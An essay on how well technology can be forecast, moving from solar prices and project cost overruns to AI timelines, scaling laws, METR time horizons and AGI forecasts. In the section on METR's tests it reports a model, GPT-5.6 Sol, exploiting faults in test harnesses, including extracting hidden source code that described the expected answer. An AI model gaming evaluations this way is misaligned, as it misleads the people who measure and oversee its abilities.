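Suppose a solar panel costs $100, its price has been falling by 10 percent a year, and *K* is 15 percent. For an 80 percent range, the table gives the factor by which the price may end up above or below the forecast.

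| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 3.0 |

The central forecast for ten years ahead is $35. With thirty years of data the range is about $17 to $70, but with five years it is about $12 to $100, so the analyst can't be confident that the panel will get cheaper at all. These ranges are a little too narrow because the analyst also has to estimate *K* and shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar.

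Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available in an earlier year and comparing it with what followed. After they adjusted for differences in volatility between technologies and for correlation between neighbouring years, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as expected from their theory. Technologies with long price records are mostly ones that people kept buying, so the method may do worse on a product chosen at random.

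An analyst can use this method without knowing why panels get cheaper, because it requires only a long record of prices. This weakens the claim that a forecaster has to understand the mechanism or see the route, but only for technologies that are already on sale. A fusion power station has no past prices, so *m* is zero and there is no current cost to start from. An analyst can't use the formula to forecast when somebody will build one, but once one exists, she could start to forecast how quickly its electricity will get cheaper.

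### Long-range forecasts checked afterwards

Fye and colleagues, in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), checked which old predictions about new technologies had come true and tested whether nine features of a forecast, including its method, source and time horizon, affected its accuracy. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

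Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the predictions quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Fye and colleagues likewise found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data. Steady improvement in computer chips may be part of the reason, since it gave forecasters a measured trend to project.

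Luke Muehlhauser was more sceptical. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, he reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many predictions were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. Usually they also couldn't be compared with the results of a simple forecasting method, so nobody could tell whether the correct ones had been difficult to make. A prediction in 1995 that computers would be faster in 2020, for example, would have been correct but easy.

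AI predictions have an especially bad reputation. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five famous ones, including the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999. They concluded that the experts were generally overconfident and that expert judgement about AI timelines was poor. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts and amateurs gave similar dates, but Katja Grace later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. Experts may still know something about when human-level AI will arrive, but most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so nobody could score the predictions.

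### Ambition, project length and salesmanship

Forecasts for immature technologies may be worse for reasons other than ignorance of the route, such as the projects taking longer. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) proposes a "First Law of Forecasting", under which accuracy is fairly high for the first year and falls to little better than chance after three to five. It also describes this as an overgeneralisation. A weather forecast is useful for up to ten days, while a forecast of life expectancy can hold for decades. The number of years therefore matters less than how quickly surprises build up in the thing being forecast.

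Neither Marshall and Meckling nor Dubos and colleagues compared mature and immature projects of the same length, so some of the pattern they found could come from the longer wait. Measuring delay as a percentage of the planned time removes only part of this effect.

Ambitious projects also tend to be complicated, and a complicated project can go wrong even if every part is familiar. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) found that errors in cost estimates depended on how well planners had defined a system and how often they changed it, as well as on how new it was.

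Engineers have long known how to build roads, so road schedules show how much it matters to settle a project's details, apart from understanding the technology. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), planners in Hong Kong who want to be 80 percent sure of finishing on time should add 75 percent to the schedule at an early stage of planning, falling to 53 percent and then 26 percent at later stages. The early figure is well above the 43 percent that Dubos and colleagues recommend for spacecraft at level 6. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but the road figures suggest that a familiar technology doesn't guarantee a reliable completion date if the project's details are unsettled.

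A more serious rival explanation is that people lower their estimates to sell a project. Ignorance alone might be expected to produce errors in both directions, but nearly all project estimates are too low. Marshall and Meckling were puzzled that so much of the error was bias. They noted that contractors wanted their proposals accepted, the military wanted money from Congress, and contracts that reimbursed all costs did little to penalize low bids. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames both honest optimism and "strategic misrepresentation", in which people understate costs to win approval.

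The audit by Fye and colleagues offers some support for this, since the forecasts it examined were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Many people who write about future technology aren't seeking funding for it, which may be why they don't share the contractors' bias.

Ignorance can also bias an honest estimate. A planner leaves out the steps she hasn't thought of, and each missing step makes the estimate too low. This seems to have happened with the process plants, because the companies were planning to spend their own money and their first estimates still averaged half the true cost. Their engineers may have understated costs to get projects approved by their own managers, but that alone doesn't explain why the errors were larger for newer technology, unless it is also easier to mislead people about something nobody has built before.

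Flyvbjerg's remedy is *reference class forecasting*, which adjusts an estimate according to how similar projects turned out. It can remove an average bias, whether from optimism or lying, but not the spread of errors around that average. By the first analyst's figures, multiplying the estimates for Marshall and Meckling's six modest systems by 1.3, their average ratio of final cost to estimate, would have given a figure within about a third of the final cost every time. Multiplying the estimates for the ten ambitious systems by their average of 5 would have given budgets five times too large for two of them and only a third of what was needed for another.

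## Artificial intelligence: how much of the route is visible in 2026

Biologists could schedule the sequencing of the human genome because they had already read short stretches of DNA and mostly had to read more. Similarly, before AI developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, they can forecast how well it will predict text. They find it much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do, and they disagree about how far those abilities will be from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

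### Forecasting how well a model predicts text

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, so better guesses mean a lower loss. A model that gave every correct token a 37 percent chance would have a loss of 0.99, and one that gave every correct token a 47 percent chance would have a loss of 0.76.

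In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss falls along a smooth curve, or scaling law, as developers use bigger models, more text and more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent.

OpenAI used a curve of this kind for GPT-4. According to its technical report of 2023, engineers trained a series of smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted their losses to the formula

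L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *C* is the computing power, *a* and *b* determine how quickly the loss falls, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The engineers made their forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using its early results, and the forecast was very close to the final loss.

Ken Thompson had learned something similar about chess when he measured how much a program gained by looking further ahead. But OpenAI's formula predicts loss from computing power, not from the year, so forecasting a date also requires guessing when somebody will buy the chips. The formula also holds only while the training method stays the same. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, and that the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing. Nobody could have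 predicted the effect of that research from the 2023 curve.

### Why a loss does not reveal an ability

The loss is an average over many tokens, most of which are unrelated to any given skill, so the same fall in loss could come from better punctuation or better algebra.

A skill can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it will solve 35 percent, and at 99 percent it will solve 90 percent. Someone who saw only the final answers would see the model go from failing most problems to solving most of them, even though its accuracy on each step rose much less.

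Forecasters can sometimes predict what an AI model will be able to do from the results of smaller models. OpenAI's engineers predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They could do this because they already had the problems and the small models could solve some of them. If no small model shows any sign of an ability, forecasters have no trend to extend. Even a measured trend can mislead them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a test of whether a model can recognise a sensible bet that happened to lose. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

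In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho collected existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. They found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models with losses below 0.8 had "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems, the probability given to the right token rose only from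 roughly 37 percent to 47 percent.

Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects more abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on this scale.

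A great deal of progress also doesn't show up in the loss. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. A forecaster in 2023 who knew every future loss would have expected very little progress before 2026.

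Forecasting an ability directly can also fail. *Think Fast*, a 2026 project, looked at the problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and measured each problem by the time a person needs to solve it. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Although the forecasters had an exact test and seven years of data, a model passed their 2028 figure within five months.

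### The length of a task as a unit of distance

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has proposed a unit in which to measure how far AI has come. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs:

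P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The model's time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, so the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length *h*/4.

The paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks instead of 170. In this version, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster who starts from 2024 instead of 2019 therefore gets an estimated doubling time less than half as long.

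By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even below that limit, METR often had to estimate how long people would take. By January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

A post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, introduced a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

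METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take humans, but the same proportional increase in length does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, each doubling added about the same difficulty. This is reassuring for forecasts that start at 16 hours, but nobody has checked whether the pattern continues up to a year.

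The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changes by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, such an error would shift a forecast by about five months. More seriously, the analysis couldn't rule out that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

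Cheating also affects the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

### From sixteen hours to three years

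Suppose a model can do 16-hour tasks half the time, and the time horizon doubles every *d* months. The wait until it reaches *H* hours is

d × log₂(H/16)

months. A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. With a doubling every four months, a one-month task is about 14 months away, a one-year task about 28 and a three-year task about 34.

| Doubling time | Months to a one-month task | Months to a one-year task | Months to a three-year task |
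|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 | 34 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 | 60 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 12 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% longer each time | 15 | 38 | 50 |

A three-year task is 36 times as long as a one-month task, but if the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI will be able to do three-year tasks only about 20 months after it can do one-month tasks. Someone who doesn't know which of the two corresponds to AGI can still give a fairly narrow range of dates, provided that AGI corresponds to some task length.

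The range is much wider if the pace is uncertain, because even a small change in the doubling time affects every later doubling. A one-year task could be 21 months away or 49. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, argued that the fast pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that developers had been quickly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budget. It put the current pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The November figure was the same, so the slowdown hadn't begun by then.

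### A forecaster changes the distance

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead base their forecasts partly on METR's measurements. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), they forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its arrival is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

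Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80 percent time horizon of three years, meaning success on 80 percent of three-year tasks. He cut the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the team added new models and switched to Time Horizon 1.1. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

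Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. The faster pace probably mattered more. A model with an 80 percent horizon of four hours is between ten and eleven doublings away from a three-year task, and saving a month and a half on each doubling brings the date forward by about 16 months. Together the two changes would save 22 months, more than his actual shift of about a year and a half, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide to his model.

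Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions no cut in his requirement. He put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. The two men work on the same model with the same data, but their medians are still two years apart.

Kokotajlo changed the requirement because of his impression of how good a new model was, and he might have been right. But he can't use METR's data to check whether one year or three is enough, because no company has yet replaced its engineers. He could have changed the requirement in the other direction after a disappointing model. In August, AI Futures Project published another update that added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work, so the forecast depends less on a single scale.

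### Success inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's graph greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He compares the graph with records from inside AI companies and finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations imply.

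OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that the company's AI agents completed without help. From March to October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

If Astra's time horizon is 40 hours and *k* is 1, it should complete about 93 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed only half as many. Much of the difference may arise because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes testers who are skilled but new to the project. Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might therefore take one of METR's testers 30, and the formula predicts that Astra would complete 57 percent of tasks that long.

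The same correction doesn't bring the 80 percent figure into line with Naam's. A quarter of 40 hours is ten hours, and a tenth of that is one hour, which is still almost four times Naam's 16 minutes. In real work the agents seem to fail at many short tasks as well as long ones. Naam had already allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

OpenAI's figures don't clearly show slower progress, however. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the agents' odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.15. By October, their odds on the shorter tasks had nearly tripled, to 0.85. Going by the March figures, tasks would have had to be about a third as long to give the agents those odds in March. The length of task they could handle at the same odds therefore doubled roughly one and a half times in seven months, or once every four to five months. That is close to METR's pace and far from Naam's. Both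 calculations may be skewed because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI as it improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

### Whether something is still missing

People who think present methods are enough can point to how long the trends have lasted. Performance has kept rising with computing power and training, nobody has found a ceiling, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. If this continues, they argue, either more computing power and training or discoveries made with AI's help will fix the remaining weaknesses.

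Their best recent evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which thezvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic removed some of the most important evidence before publication, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration could end when the money runs out.

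Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a machine needs a world model to predict the results of its actions and plan at several levels of detail, as a person planning a wedding chooses the month before the napkins. He proposed a design that would learn this model largely by observation, predicting general features of the world and ignoring unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

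He thinks scaling language models is the wrong route, and that no doubling time can show how far away the right one is. However, at least one limit he saw in language models has not held. In a 2022 interview he said that text alone would not teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but later models could explain this easily. His larger claim, about planning and acting in the physical world, doesn't depend on that example, and METR's software tasks hardly test it.

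The doubts Steve Newman raised on Second Thoughts are about ideas that nobody has identified yet. He pointed to o1, OpenAI's 2024 model, which could sustain a long chain of reasoning because of a new approach to training rather than greater scale. Newman expected that more such breakthroughs would be needed and that researchers might not recognise what was missing until they reached the limits of current methods.

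Events since then partly support both sides. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that Newman was right about the importance of the new training approach, since it brought most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the approach arrived soon enough to keep METR's trend going. A trend can depend on ideas that nobody had when it began, as the fall in the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 did. Such a trend will continue only if researchers, or their machines, keep finding new ideas at a similar rate.

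Other critics object to measuring progress by tasks at all. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether AI progress is speeding up, and a distance to AGI given in hours or points is meaningless.

This objection is too strong if it applies to every use of a time horizon. A company that wants to automate software tasks can directly use the length of task a model can complete, whether or not that length measures capability in general. The objection does count against using time horizons to forecast when AGI will arrive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself denies that an eight-hour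 horizon would mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear measures of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

In November METR tried to test models' judgment as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

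Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so someone who thinks important ideas are missing would expect judgment to lag behind coding. Someone who thinks present methods are enough can reply that the lag is temporary. Both sides could test this by checking whether scores on the same judgment tasks rise over the next year or two. OpenAI's researchers already disagree. They said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind Astra, and one of them thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

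### Yudkowsky's expectation in 2026

In 2017 Yudkowsky expected AI timelines to stay unclear until very near the end. METR's early results allow a partial test of that prediction. In April 2025 its researchers measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, then one of the best models. They knew that time horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024.

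Astra appeared almost 17 months later. Its time horizon would have been between nine and ten hours at the slower pace and about 33 hours at the faster pace. The reported figure was about 40 hours, or a working week. Someone who trusted the recent trend would have made a good forecast without knowing how engineers would achieve the gains. But the older trend had six years of data behind it, and she would have needed a good reason to reject it.

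Other evidence supports Yudkowsky. Pachocki leads research at one of the most advanced AI companies and can't say what its next models will be able to do. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic substantially, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. These people have unusually good information, and Yudkowsky had allowed that insiders at the leading project might foresee more than others.

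Forecasts for AGI are still far apart, and differing definitions explain only part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues point out that some leaders of frontier AI companies expect it within one to four years, whereas the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to take much longer. Yudkowsky predicted this disagreement both for the decades before AGI and for the years just before it, so it doesn't indicate whether AGI is years or decades away.

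His expectation would be wrong if forecasters agreed on a date for AGI long in advance and that date turned out to be right, which nobody can check until AGI arrives. Unlike in 2017, forecasters can now measure the speed of progress on software tasks and use it to forecast progress a year or two ahead, with some success.

Some claims about the near future can be tested much sooner. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that phrase precisely enough to test the prediction, then gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true.
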